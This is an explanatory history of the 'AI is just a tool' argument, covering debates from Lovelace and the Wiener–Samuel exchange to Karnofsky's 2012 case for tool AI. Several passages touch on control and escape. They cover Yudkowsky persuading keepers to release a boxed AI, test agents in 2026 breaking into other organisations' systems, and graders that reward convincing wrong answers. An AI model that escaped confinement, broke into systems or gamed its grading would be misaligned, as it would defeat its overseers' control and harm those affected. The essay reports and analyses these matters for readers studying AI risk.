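# The history of the "it's just a tool" argument in debates about AI risk

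## What people mean when they call AI just a tool

"It's just a tool" is a common reply to warnings about artificial intelligence (AI). People who give this reply hold that an AI system is an instrument, like a hammer or a spreadsheet, and that any harm comes from whoever builds or uses it. The reply is about as old as the electronic computer. It has since appeared in online debates, company speeches, legislation and, by 2026, lawsuits over software that carries out work by itself. The warnings range from botched purchases to the possibility that very capable systems escape human control and kill many people, or everyone, which is what "AI risk" usually refers to.

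The phrase "just a tool" expresses the instrument view, which is the idea that AI is a means to human ends and has no ends of its own. People use the phrase to make at least six different claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest.

### An exchange about tools and agents

On the American television programme *The Daily Show*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". He meant that AI is the first technology able to make decisions and invent ideas by itself, and that it could take power away from the people who created it. He has made the point often. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, he calls AI an alien agent, and Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) records him repeating the contrast at Davos in January 2026.

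Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, responded directly to the television interview in *AI is not an agent* (2025). Margaryan argues that an agent needs forethought, intentions and the ability to monitor and reflect on its own conduct, and that current machines have none of these. Margaryan also argues that AI should stay firmly under human control, and that when people speak of agency passing to machines, it has really passed to those who design and control them.

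Harari calls anything that decides and invents by itself an "agent", while Margaryan says an agent must also reflect on what it is doing. A system could easily meet Harari's definition and fail Margaryan's. Both would then be right about the word, but whether the system could take power from anyone would remain an open question. The statement that people should keep control is a recommendation, and gives no reason to think that they can. Margaryan's essay also warns that people may grow dependent on these tools and on the logic built into them, so it doesn't treat the word "tool" as settling the matter.

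Other writers use the phrase more bluntly. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. A response on the website Mind Matters (2025) calls AI "a tool, nothing more" and complains that the book directs attention to a fictional future and away from damage to real people now. That complaint is about priorities, and whether it is fair doesn't depend on whether AI is a tool or an agent.

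### The six claims

The table gives each claim with an example of how someone might put it in conversation.

| Claim | Content | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience claim | A machine does only what people told it to do, so nothing comes out that nobody put in. | "The program did exactly what its code says." | Factual |
| No-goals claim | A machine has no will or aims, so it cannot work against anyone. | "A chatbot doesn't want anything, so it can't turn on you." | Factual; a forecast when it covers future systems |
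| Advice-only claim | Developers can build AI that informs people and leaves the acting to them, and such AI is safe and useful enough. | "Let it draw up the plan, and let a person decide whether to carry it out." | Forecast |
| Control claim | People can keep control of AI by the ordinary means they use for other technologies. | "Cars became safer as engineers improved them, and so will AI." | Forecast |
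| Responsibility claim | People and companies, never the machine, answer for the harm it does. | "If your software empties my account, you owe me the money." | Rule |
| Use-regulation claim | Law should govern what people do with AI and leave the making of models alone. | "Prosecute the fraudster and leave the maker of the text generator alone." | Rule |

Events can show that a factual claim or a forecast is false, but they can only make a rule about blame or law look better or worse. For instance, someone who wants to regulate only how AI is used is probably assuming that the authorities can catch harm at the point of use, and the rule looks worse if they can't.

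The advice-only claim, the least familiar of the six, is that developers could build AI that works out and explains options but does not carry them out. Holden Karnofsky gave the claim its best-known form in 2012, calling such a system "tool AI". The existence of systems that do act does not by itself refute the claim, since it is about what could be built. A harder question is whether people would settle for a system that only advises.

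Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a recent version of the control claim in September 2026, when he argued that governments should regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm and compared AI to the car, which became safer as it developed (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*). Huang does not dismiss safety work. The same month, Nvidia released a product that confines AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks using software and accounts) to isolated environments and cuts them off if they try to leave. But the comparison with cars depends on early failures being small enough to learn from. Engineers and regulators learned from decades of crashes, each of which harmed few people. People who fear a loss of control over AI doubt that its early failures will all be that small, and this disagreement matters more to the control claim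 than whether AI resembles a car in other ways.

The two rules can lead to opposite conclusions, and the word "tool" can be used to support both. For example, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* recounts that in 2024 Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, opposed penalising the maker of a writing tool that other people might use to deceive. It also recounts that in September 2026 he invoked tools to argue that companies are responsible for what their agents do.

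### Why the claims are independent

In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It had no will and ran exactly as he had written it. Morris had programmed it to install another copy one time in seven even when a computer reported already having one, and he badly underestimated how often that would happen. Copies piled up, machines across the United States stalled, and he had no way to recall the program. A jury convicted him in 1990.

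The Morris worm fits three of the claims people make when they call AI just a tool, because it followed its code, had no goals of its own, and was its creator's responsibility. It does not fit the claim that people stay in control, at least for the days that administrators needed to clear their machines. A program without goals can therefore escape its creator's control, so showing that AI has no goals does not show that anyone can stop it.

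People can also be legally responsible for the conduct of something that has its own aims. Employees have their own aims, sometimes hostile to their employer's, yet in many legal systems the employer must pay for wrongs they commit in the course of their work. Dog owners are in a similar position. A court could therefore make a company pay for an AI system's conduct whether or not the system has aims, and the ruling would not show that the company was in control.

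The legal scholar Simon Chesterman makes much the same distinction in *They can book trips and manage work projects* (2026). He argues that law can deal with many of the mistakes AI agents make, but that harder questions arise once delegation turns into loss of control. One reason is that liability mostly applies after harm has occurred, and it requires a defendant who can pay and a loss that money can at least partly repair.

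Whether a system only gives advice is also independent of whether it has aims. Developers could restrict a system with aims to answering questions, or give a bank's passwords to a system that has none.

Some people reach the reassuring conclusion by denying the instrument view. The technology journalist Carl Franzen worries far more about people using AI against one another than about AI itself, as many defenders of the tool argument would. But *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) rests much of its case on the prediction that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence. Someone who holds the no-goals claim can't make this argument, because a system that values something has at least one goal. If the prediction fails, Franzen expects people to fight back, partly with comparably powerful AI systems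 that are on their side, which goes beyond the ordinary means in the control claim.

### Instruments, neutrality and politics

The philosophical version of the instrument view applies to all technology, not just AI. Heidegger's *The Question Concerning Technology*, an essay of the early 1950s, starts from two statements that everyone knows: technology is a means to an end, and technology is a human activity. He combined them into what he called the "instrumental and anthropological definition of technology". He did not think the definition false, and wrote that it fits a jet aircraft or a power plant as well as it fits a sawmill in the Black Forest.

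Heidegger objected that a definition can be correct about a thing and still miss what the thing essentially is. To call something a means is to say that it helps bring something about, so he went back to Greek ideas of causation. From these he argued that making things is a way of "revealing" them, or bringing them to light, and that modern technology reveals nature as a stock of supplies on call. A hydroelectric plant, for example, turns the Rhine into a supplier of water power, which an old wooden bridge does not. People who see the plant only as a means to electricity overlook this change, which is why Heidegger thought it worst of all to regard technology as neutral.

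A reader can accept Heidegger's whole essay and still hold that machines, including the power plant on the Rhine, have no goals. Heidegger comes closer to the current dispute when he remarks that the will to master technology becomes more urgent as technology threatens to slip from human control. Anyone who thinks of technology purely as a means will try to solve the problem by handling technology better, and may keep trying whether or not that is possible.

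The neutrality thesis is the idea that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself, and that whether it does good or harm depends on how people use it. This differs from the instrumental definition, which is that a technology is a means to an end, though people often confuse the two. A thumbscrew, for example, is a means to an end, but few people would call it neutral.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner attacked the thesis in a 1980 essay, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?". His most famous example is the low overpasses that the planner Robert Moses built over the parkways of Long Island. According to Winner, Moses made them too low for buses in order to keep away poor and Black New Yorkers, who depended on public transport. Later scholars disputed the story, partly because the parkways' rules already banned buses. But Winner's argument does not rest only on Moses, because he also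 held that some technologies require a particular social order, as the atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command.

Winner's argument bears mainly on the claim that the law should regulate how a technology is used. If designers settle some of a technology's consequences before anyone uses it, a law that covers only users applies after those consequences are set. A legislator might accept that and still prefer to regulate uses, because they are easier to define or police. The argument doesn't show that artifacts can have aims, since an overpass can have political effects without having any aims of its own.

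### Written programs and learned ones

In a program written by hand, a person chose each rule. A spam filter might have a line that moves any message containing the words "you have won" to the junk folder. The programmer can find that line, read it and delete it.

Programmers build a learned system differently. They write a training procedure and collect examples, perhaps a million messages that people have already sorted into junk and not junk. The filter consists largely of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it sorts a message. These numbers start out more or less random, so the filter's first answers are too. The procedure compares each answer with the correct one, calculates which way to change each number to reduce the error, and changes it slightly. After enough rounds the filter works, although nobody wrote down the rules it uses.

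Developers first train large language models, the learned systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection. They then train the models further by grading their answers or their success at tasks. This adjusts the numbers inside the model towards whatever scored well, which may differ from what the developers wanted. If a grader cannot tell correct answers from convincing wrong ones, training will favour both.

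The claim that AI only does what people told it to do is ambiguous when applied to learned systems. A computer running such a system still executes its arithmetic instructions exactly. But "what people told it to do" could refer to those instructions, the training examples, the grading, the user's request or the developer's intention, and these can conflict. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the programmer Arthur Samuel were already arguing about learning machines and their instructions in 1960.

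The ambiguity came up again in the summer of 2026, after AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Mike Masnick, who writes about technology and law on Techdirt, objected to calling these agents "rogue". He wrote that they were doing "literally what they were asked to do", which was to accomplish a goal by any means necessary. But by his own account, the agents found the means themselves. If agents count as obedient whatever means they use, their obedience offers little reassurance to people whose computers they might break into.

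Learning also affects the control claim, because a developer who dislikes a learned behaviour has no line of code to delete and must retrain the system or put restraints around it. Even the response on Mind Matters concedes that people cannot determine precisely which values in a neural network led to a given result. But whether a program was learned or written by hand does not settle the no-goals claim. A learned spam filter has no real goals, while a hand-written chess program searches for checkmate.

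### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Speeches, essays and testimony show who made which claim and when, but not whether the claim was true. The speaker's interests are a poor guide to that too. Hong notes that fast AI development helps Nvidia sell chips, but that a turn towards security against rogue agents would also increase demand for chips.

Theoretical arguments start from assumptions. A proof that a certain kind of goal-seeking system would resist being switched off refutes the claim that no machine could ever have a reason to resist. Experiments are needed to find out whether any existing model is that kind of system.

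Researchers can place a trained model in a controlled situation and watch what it does. One clear case of a behaviour refutes the claim that machines never do it, but is weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use, since researchers often design the situation to bring it out. Good behaviour in a test also does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Nor does behaviour settle whether a model has intentions in Margaryan's sense. That may not matter much for the control claim, because a system that acts as though it had a harmful aim needs restraining either way.

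The record of AI agents in use involves real accounts and real losses, but it usually lacks the total number of uses needed to calculate a failure rate. Newspapers report strange failures rather than uneventful days, and the companies tend to hold the logs. A long record without incidents would support the claim that people control the systems that produced it, but would be weaker evidence for more capable systems.

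Surveys and experiments on people can measure how the word "tool" changes their judgement of danger or blame, but they cannot show whether the word describes AI accurately.

Statutes and court rulings determine who pays, or who has broken the law, in a particular place. Masnick reported that in the summer of 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled that under the federal hacking law a person, not the agentic tool, does the "accessing". That ruling interprets a statute, which Congress could rewrite without any change to the software.

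## Early computing: whether machines only do what they are told, 1843 to 1981

The claim that a machine does only what people tell it to do is older than any working computer. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would have taken instructions from punched cards, but he never built it. Ada Lovelace translated an article about the design from French and added her own notes. The historian of psychology Christopher Green recounts that the notes appeared in the September 1843 issue of *Scientific Memoirs*. In them she warned readers against exaggerating the engine's powers, writing that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

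Lovelace was describing a single design, but later writers turned her remark into a rule about computers in general. Mark Halpern, for instance, used her words as a heading in *No Ghost in the Machine*, published in The American Scholar. He argued that a computer is valuable precisely because it cannot think, and so keeps people's own thoughts in a form that can run.

Alan Turing answered Lovelace in 1950 in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the paper in which he proposed judging a machine by whether its typed conversation could pass for a person's. Goncalves (2020) traces that proposal to a scientific controversy, notably with the physicist Douglas Hartree, the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Hartree had quoted Lovelace's remark in a 1949 book and added that it did not rule out a machine that learned, and Turing agreed with him.

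Turing also disputed the idea that a machine can never surprise anyone. Machines often surprised him, he wrote, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He attributed the opposite belief to the fallacy that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. For example, the rules of chess determine the best moves in every position, but a person can know all the rules and still lose every game.

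In his other reply, Turing suggested writing a program something like a child's mind and then educating it. He expected its teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". The teacher could therefore truthfully claim to have supplied everything in the program without being able to say what it contained.

### Wiener before 1960

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), coined the name cybernetics for the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In cybernetics, a thing can have a goal without a will. The historian Sungook Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, explains that Wiener saw no essential difference between a person's intentional movements and a torpedo following its target. Both work by feedback. The torpedo measures how far off course it is, steers to reduce the error, and measures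 again.

Wiener's early worries about machines were mostly about the people using them. In a 1949 essay drafted for *The New York Times*, which never printed it, he predicted that machines would do what people asked of them, which might not be what people ought to have asked (quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*). In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he described decision-making machines as "helpless by themselves" and feared that some people would use them to control the rest. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes a 1952 essay in which Wiener denied that the danger came from any independent will in the machine and said the dangers were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

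A defender of the tool argument could use that sentence unchanged today. But Wiener based it partly on a technical judgment that machines were far simpler than the brain and likely to stay that way.

### Wiener's case against "nothing comes out"

In December 1959 Wiener lectured to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago, and its journal *Science* published a version the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacked what he called the attitude of the man in the street. People said that nothing could come out of a machine that nobody had put in. They took this to mean that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who could step in and change its course at any time, so they laughed off the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might one day rule mankind.

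Wiener was therefore attacking both the claim that machines only do what they are told and the inference that people can control them as a result. He granted that people might, in principle, eventually be able to understand any machine's behaviour, but perhaps only after it had finished its work, or even generations later.

Wiener had two reasons for thinking so. One was that people may react too slowly to control fast machines. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though the brakes work, and Wiener thought that the operator of a fast machine might likewise not know until too late that it was time to use a working off switch. He compared such operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but whose brains no longer receive signals about the muscles' position. These patients cannot stand because they do not know that they are falling.

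The other reason was that machines could learn. Wiener's example was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the man who wrote it. He concluded that such programs "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. He admitted that the program chose from a fixed set of factors, but the people who had played it told him that its tactics and its way of weighing those factors were original.

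The most durable argument in the essay holds whether or not machines can be original. Wiener imagined an automatically controlled bottle factory told to produce as many bottles as possible. It might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple use a charm to wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. A learning machine trained on war games could make the same kind of mistake, pursuing a win on points under the rules of the game even if the country did not survive.

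In each of these cases the machine, or the charm, does exactly what someone told it to do, so the obedience claim is true, but the owner of the bottle factory is ruined anyway. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started "had better be quite sure" that they have given it the purpose they really want. In *God and Golem, Inc*, which he finished in 1963, he wrote that a "goal-seeking mechanism" would not necessarily seek people's own goals unless they designed it to. He did not expect safety devices to solve the problem, because an engineer can make a pump fail harmlessly only after recognising how it might fail dangerously.

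Wiener's comparison with slavery is weaker than the bottle factory example because it depends on the machine having wishes of its own. He wrote that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He pictured a clever Greek philosopher dominating his dull Roman master. But the philosopher had his own wishes before anyone enslaved him, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would acquire any.

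### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* in September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that except for the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* quotes the core of his argument but omits the phrase "Wiener to the contrary", which Pessimists Archive includes.

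Samuel said that any intentions a machine appeared to have were either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer had laid down. He argued that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel made his case at greater length to Gilbert Burck of *Fortune*. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports that the program was by then beating Samuel consistently. Samuel didn't think this made it superior to him, because it used no technique unknown to people. It won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it carry out in seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. He expected much more from later machines, which would change their own rules, change the way they changed them, and even design more powerful successors.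 But they could do none of this until someone had shown them how to proceed, and showing them would require people to understand more than they did. He concluded that people would therefore stay on top.

This argument is better than the slogan that nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in. It gives a reason why a machine's makers would stay in control of it, which is that they could not have built it without understanding it.

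Some of Samuel's contemporaries accepted the option he thought absurd. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written one of the first programs to prove theorems, told Burck that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer, since genes program people at birth and experience programs them afterward. If they are right, the claim that machines only do what they are told is much less reassuring, because humans too would produce only what heredity and upbringing had put in, and they work against one another all the time.

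### Who decided what in the checkers program

Samuel's program looked some moves ahead and scored each position it might reach. To calculate a score, it measured several features of the position, multiplied each by a weight expressing its importance, and added the results. It then chose the move that led to the best score, assuming that the opponent would also play well.

The real program used many features, but three are enough to show how learning could change its play. Piece advantage is how many more pieces the program has than its opponent, mobility is how freely it can move, and centre control is how many central squares it controls. Suppose, using invented numbers, the weights start at 10 for piece advantage, 4 for mobility and 1 for centre control, and after many games of self-play they are 10, 1 and 3. The program has to choose between two moves.

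| Move | Piece advantage | Mobility | Centre control | Score before self-play | Score after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 10 + 12 + 1 = 23 | 10 + 3 + 3 = 16 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 + 4 + 4 = 18 | 10 + 1 + 12 = 23 |

The program picks move A before self-play and move B afterwards. The board and the code are the same, and only two numbers in the program's memory have changed.

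In 1959 Samuel described the procedure that changed those numbers. One copy of the program learned by playing against another. At each turn the learning copy scored the current position directly, then again by looking several moves ahead. The second score drew on more information, so the program treated the gap between the two as an error. It tracked which features tended to accompany errors in each direction and adjusted their weights so that the first score would better predict the second. Samuel fixed the weight on piece advantage, which kept the score tied to something that matters for winning.

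So Samuel decided which features the program could use, how it combined them and how it learned. By fixing one weight, he also roughly set its goal. But he did not decide that centre control should count for three times as much as mobility, or choose move B. Those results came from applying his learning rule to games the program played against itself.

Samuel "put in" the final weights in the sense that they followed from things he had written, and with unlimited time and paper he could have worked them out by hand. On this reading, the claim that machines only do what they are told is true of his program, but it would have been just as true if the program had learned to play terribly. The claim is false if "put in" means that Samuel knew the weights or intended the program to have them. Wiener drew the same distinction when he granted that the designer had "in one sense" built in the program's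 unexpected intelligence, without having foreseen all of its new habits.

In Samuel's terms, the learned preference for the centre is a "subsidiary intention". He was right about where it came from, but the programmer would not necessarily approve of every aim that derives from his own. The aim of maximum output, for example, derives from the factory owner's wish to make money, but pursuing it bankrupts him.

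Samuel was also right that his program had nothing like a will. It could weigh only features of the checkers board, so no amount of self-play could have led it to annoy its opponent or resist being switched off. That safety came from his short list of features, not from a general law about machines. Large language models have no such list, because training determines their features as well as their weights, and researchers now run experiments to find out what the models have learned.

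Wiener drew too strong a conclusion from Samuel's losses to his own checkers program. He argued that a designer who had foreseen all of the program's habits should have had no trouble beating it. But a pocket calculator does long division better than its designer, even though it has no habits that its designer didn't foresee. Samuel's explanation, that the program won by speed and accuracy, fits the losses equally well. Wiener himself recorded that Samuel was no expert at checkers and that, after some instruction and practice, he could beat the program again for a time.

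It hardly matters for control which of them explained the defeats correctly, because a program that works faster than its operator is as hard to correct in time as one that has found an original strategy. Wiener had made that argument separately.

### The exception Samuel allowed

Samuel admitted to Burck that his reasoning had an apparent exception. People might one day build a machine as complex as the brain that could act independently of them. Researchers had already made a start with "adaptive" machines, whose internal connections grew stronger after successful responses. The best known was Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which learned to recognise letters and numbers.

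Samuel thought the danger remote because too little was known about the brain's wiring for anyone to copy it. He said success was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck estimated that a copy would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents for each brain cell and 1 cent for each connection. That total is right only if all of the brain's 10 billion cells connect to one another. With the average of 100 connections per cell that Burck gives in the same article, the cost would be about $10.5 billion.

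The larger mistake was to assume that engineers would have to copy the wiring. The neural networks behind current AI systems descend from machines like the Perceptron, and training sets their connections. This matters for Samuel's argument because he told Burck that people's control over a mechanical brain would grow as their understanding of thinking grew. That assurance would no longer apply if people found a way to build capable machines without first understanding how they worked.

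### Reassurance and the computer business

The dispute took place while computers were spreading quickly. American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later, according to Hong. Worry about automation was widespread, so the people who built and sold computers had good reason to sound reassuring.

Paul Armer, who worked on computing at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, observed how hastily engineers denied that computers could think in "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines", a paper of the early 1960s. One of their standard replies was that the machine only does what people tell it to do, which Armer called the "obedient slave argument". He also quoted a letter whose writer thought that "problem solver" sounded friendlier than "intelligent machine". The writer was choosing words for their effect on the public, though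 a description chosen to soothe can still be accurate.

According to a well-known story, IBM feared that talk of thinking machines would scare customers away, so it instructed its salesmen to say that computers were obedient and could do only what they were programmed to do. The story is plausible, but it usually rests on recollections from years later, with no memo or sales manual to support it, so it is weak evidence of company policy.

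Samuel's recollections only loosely fit the story that IBM wanted to hide its machines' ability to learn. In *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, a talk he drafted in his eighties, Samuel (1983) said that IBM "did not take kindly" to an engineer spending company time on checkers. He remembered the objection as being to wasted time, and said he had added the learning feature partly to make the project respectable. He did much of the work on his own time, and got hours on the machines partly because his program was useful for testing them. At one stage the test crews let him use the new computers from 11 at night until 7 in the morning, and one night he ran learning experiments on four of them. IBM also published his 1959 paper in its own research journal, which suggests it was not trying to hide that its machines could learn.

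Samuel worked for IBM when he answered Wiener, and Pessimists Archive presents his answer as an example of large companies pushing back against alarming talk. But he held the same opinion two decades later, long after he had left IBM for Stanford University, so there is little reason to think he was only repeating his employer's message.

### Samuel's view in 1981

In 1981 the mathematician P. R. Masani asked Samuel to comment on Wiener's 1952 essay. Samuel found it level-headed, unlike Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". On 3 March he drafted a review that quoted the passage about human stupidities and shortcomings and attributed it to Wiener's low opinion of what computers could do. By the next day he had decided to endorse the passage. Samuel (1981) wrote that computers had become far more complex since 1952, "but the conclusion is still valid". In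 another draft he complained that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for man's failings.

The complaint was partly unfair to Wiener, who blamed people too. In *God and Golem, Inc* he criticised "gadget worshipers", who admire machines partly because they can blame a machine for a dangerous decision. He predicted that whoever pressed the button in an atomic war would soothe his conscience this way. Asked in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he said they might, and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". Both men therefore accepted that people are responsible for what their machines do, but they disagreed about whether those people would also be able to stop them.

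Samuel also thought that events had settled the matter. He wrote that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good. That good was a weak test of Wiener's fears, which in 1960 were largely about machines that learned, because very few such machines were in use by 1981. Two years later, Samuel himself told AI researchers that learning was "still not noticable" in their systems and that it embarrassed him to find textbooks still describing his work from twenty years before. He called learning the central problem of the field and urged them to return to it.

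In the same talk, Samuel explained that computers do not learn to speak as children do because they lack a child's instinctive desire to learn. He called them "obedient servants" that would learn if people told them to and told them how. He saw no tension between wanting machines to learn far more and expecting them to stay obedient, because he regarded learning as another instruction they carried out.

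### Programs that nobody understands

By the early 1960s some writers were more worried that people would stop using their own judgement than about what computers might do. David L. Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur L. Kobler argued in *Science* that computers encouraged people to escape responsibility. In Burck's summary, a computer gives neat, consistent judgements without hesitation, which tempts people to accept a partial answer as a full one. For example, highway planners might compute the cheapest route and never ask whether the road would be ugly. Johnson and Kobler also feared that military systems would react so fast that the officers nominally in charge would have no time to use their judgement.

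Burck thought these warnings valid but one-sided. He pointed out that most computers belonged to businesses, and argued that a company that handed its judgement over to a machine would lose to smarter competitors. This is an early form of the control claim, in which the market corrects the mistake. This works when bad decisions soon cost a company money and its rivals decide better, but it does little to restrain an army or an industry in which every firm relies on the same kind of system.

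Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was best known for ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was dismayed that people who knew how it worked still confided in it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that machines had already outrun human understanding, as Wiener had warned, and that they had done so without any learning.

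He meant large programs that teams had pieced together over many years. By the time such a program was in full use, most of its programmers had moved on, and no person or small group could still explain how it worked. Yet governments and companies had come to depend on it for their decisions. People had written every instruction, so the claim that machines only do what they are told was true of each line, but nobody could say what the lines did together or what criteria the program used to decide.

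Weizenbaum's objection therefore applies to ordinary programs as well as to the learning machines that Wiener and Samuel disagreed about. It also counts against Samuel's assurance that understanding would keep people in control, because the builders' understanding of a system can disappear while the system keeps running. A patient reader could recover some of it from the code, but organisations seldom paid for that work. Weizenbaum thought the loss also made such systems hard to change, because people who did not understand a program could not alter it much without the risk of breaking it beyond repair, so they tended to leave its rules alone.

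## Online debates over tool AI, 2000 to 2014

Wiener and Samuel had argued about what machines are like, but from about 2000, people writing on mailing lists and blogs argued about which machines to build. Most of these writers accepted that a very capable program might pursue its goals in harmful ways. Some proposed to avoid the danger by building systems that would only give answers, so the tool argument became a way to design AI rather than a claim about all machines.

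### Oracles and boxes

These writers were mostly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people at all intellectual work, and perhaps far more capable. They called an AGI that only answered questions an oracle. Some also proposed to "box" an AGI by running it on an isolated computer and letting it communicate only with its keepers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, a small charity devoted to the risks of AGI, thought the AGI might persuade its keepers to release it. He had played the AI in typed conversations with volunteers, some of whom agreed to let him out.

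The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case for an oracle in *Re: Passive AI*, a message to the SL4 mailing list. Bostrom (2005) wrote that it seemed easier to specify the goal of answering a question within simple limits, such as five seconds, a particular set of circuits and information sources, and a ten-page printout, than the goal of remaking the world well. The owners could then ask the oracle how to build more ambitious AI safely. Bostrom was replying to Michael Wilson, another member of the list, who had warned that an oracle asked for a plan can change the world through whoever carries the plan out.

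Others thought that an oracle would need no goals. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that an AI must decide which information to gather and which lines of thought to follow, so something has to steer those decisions. Someone who says "7:30" when asked the time doesn't feel that they are pursuing a goal, but they have turned their head to read a watch they bought for that purpose. He argued that making an oracle behave as its designers meant was a large part of the problem they hoped to avoid, though he did not say that an oracle was impossible.

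### A funder and a donor

Holden Karnofsky came to the subject through GiveWell, the charity evaluator he had co-founded, because donors kept asking it about a small organisation called the Singularity Institute. A June 2010 post on GiveWell's blog said that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that too many people laughed off the discussion, but it did not recommend the Institute. Karnofsky's argument for tools was therefore also about whether the Institute deserved support.

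In May 2011 Karnofsky called Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the Singularity Institute, and the two continued by email until late June. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, joined the call and doubted that the Institute's categories of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply to whatever happened. The published exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), contains most of the arguments that others repeated over the next three years.

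Karnofsky asked why a computer that could predict the results of different actions could not simply report them. Tallinn answered that the calculation might itself have side effects, such as turning the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or test an answer. Karnofsky then reduced his idea to a program of two lines, which predicted the outcome of a hypothetical action and printed the prediction. Five days later he sent a fuller version, with these steps:

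1. Work out what the user wants and turn it into a rule for scoring outcomes.
2. Take each possible action in turn and predict its outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. Score the outcome, and keep the action if it beats the best one so far.
4. Report the winning action in a display that breaks it into parts and shows the likely consequences at different times.

Karnofsky thought only the prediction step had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. When he asked Tallinn which step worried him, Tallinn named the prediction step.

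Tallinn also pointed out that someone could wrap the tool in a trivial "master" program that would repeatedly query it for the best action and carry that action out. In his example, the program kept querying the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce atmospheric oxygen. Karnofsky agreed that such an extension would probably be easy to write. Tallinn added that groups with competing systems would be under pressure not to leave them idle while they waited for a person. Karnofsky accepted this too but thought it mattered little, because the first greedy or reckless owner would probably have already used the tool's advice to take over the world.

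Karnofsky called his imagined tool "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He thought it would be safe only in well-meaning hands, and only in the sense that it would not act against its user.

On 24 June Tallinn summarized Karnofsky's position, as he understood it, as the belief that three things were together at least 99% likely: the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to make another kind of AGI. If the three are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 99.7%. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10%. Karnofsky replied that the summary was not exactly his position but was close enough for now. Tallinn had already agreed that such a tool was possible, so his low figure concerned whether the world could safely count on getting only tools.

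### Google Maps and the two procedures

Karnofsky made his case in public on 11 May 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He posted it only on Less Wrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, because he believed everyone interested would see it there. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. Users who dislike the route can change the settings or ignore it, and nothing would lead the software to trick them into taking it.

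Karnofsky contrasted tools with agents. Both first calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the existing data. A tool then explains that action, its likely effects and the main alternatives to a person, while an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky argued that almost all existing software kept the calculation separate from the step that followed, so programmers could replace an instruction to act with an instruction to report. He concluded that people should picture AGI as a tool by default.

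The Institute hoped to develop a theory for building an agent with goals good for humanity. Karnofsky thought this reckless. He put the chance of a catastrophe above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the design, because nobody could test such a system experimentally before releasing it. He therefore considered agents at least as dangerous as the Institute did, unlike people who call AI a tool to dismiss the risk.

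He also insisted that a tool was different from an oracle in a box. As he read the earlier discussions, a boxed oracle was a hostile system with its own goals, and people hoped to force answers out of it. A tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no reason to escape or deceive.

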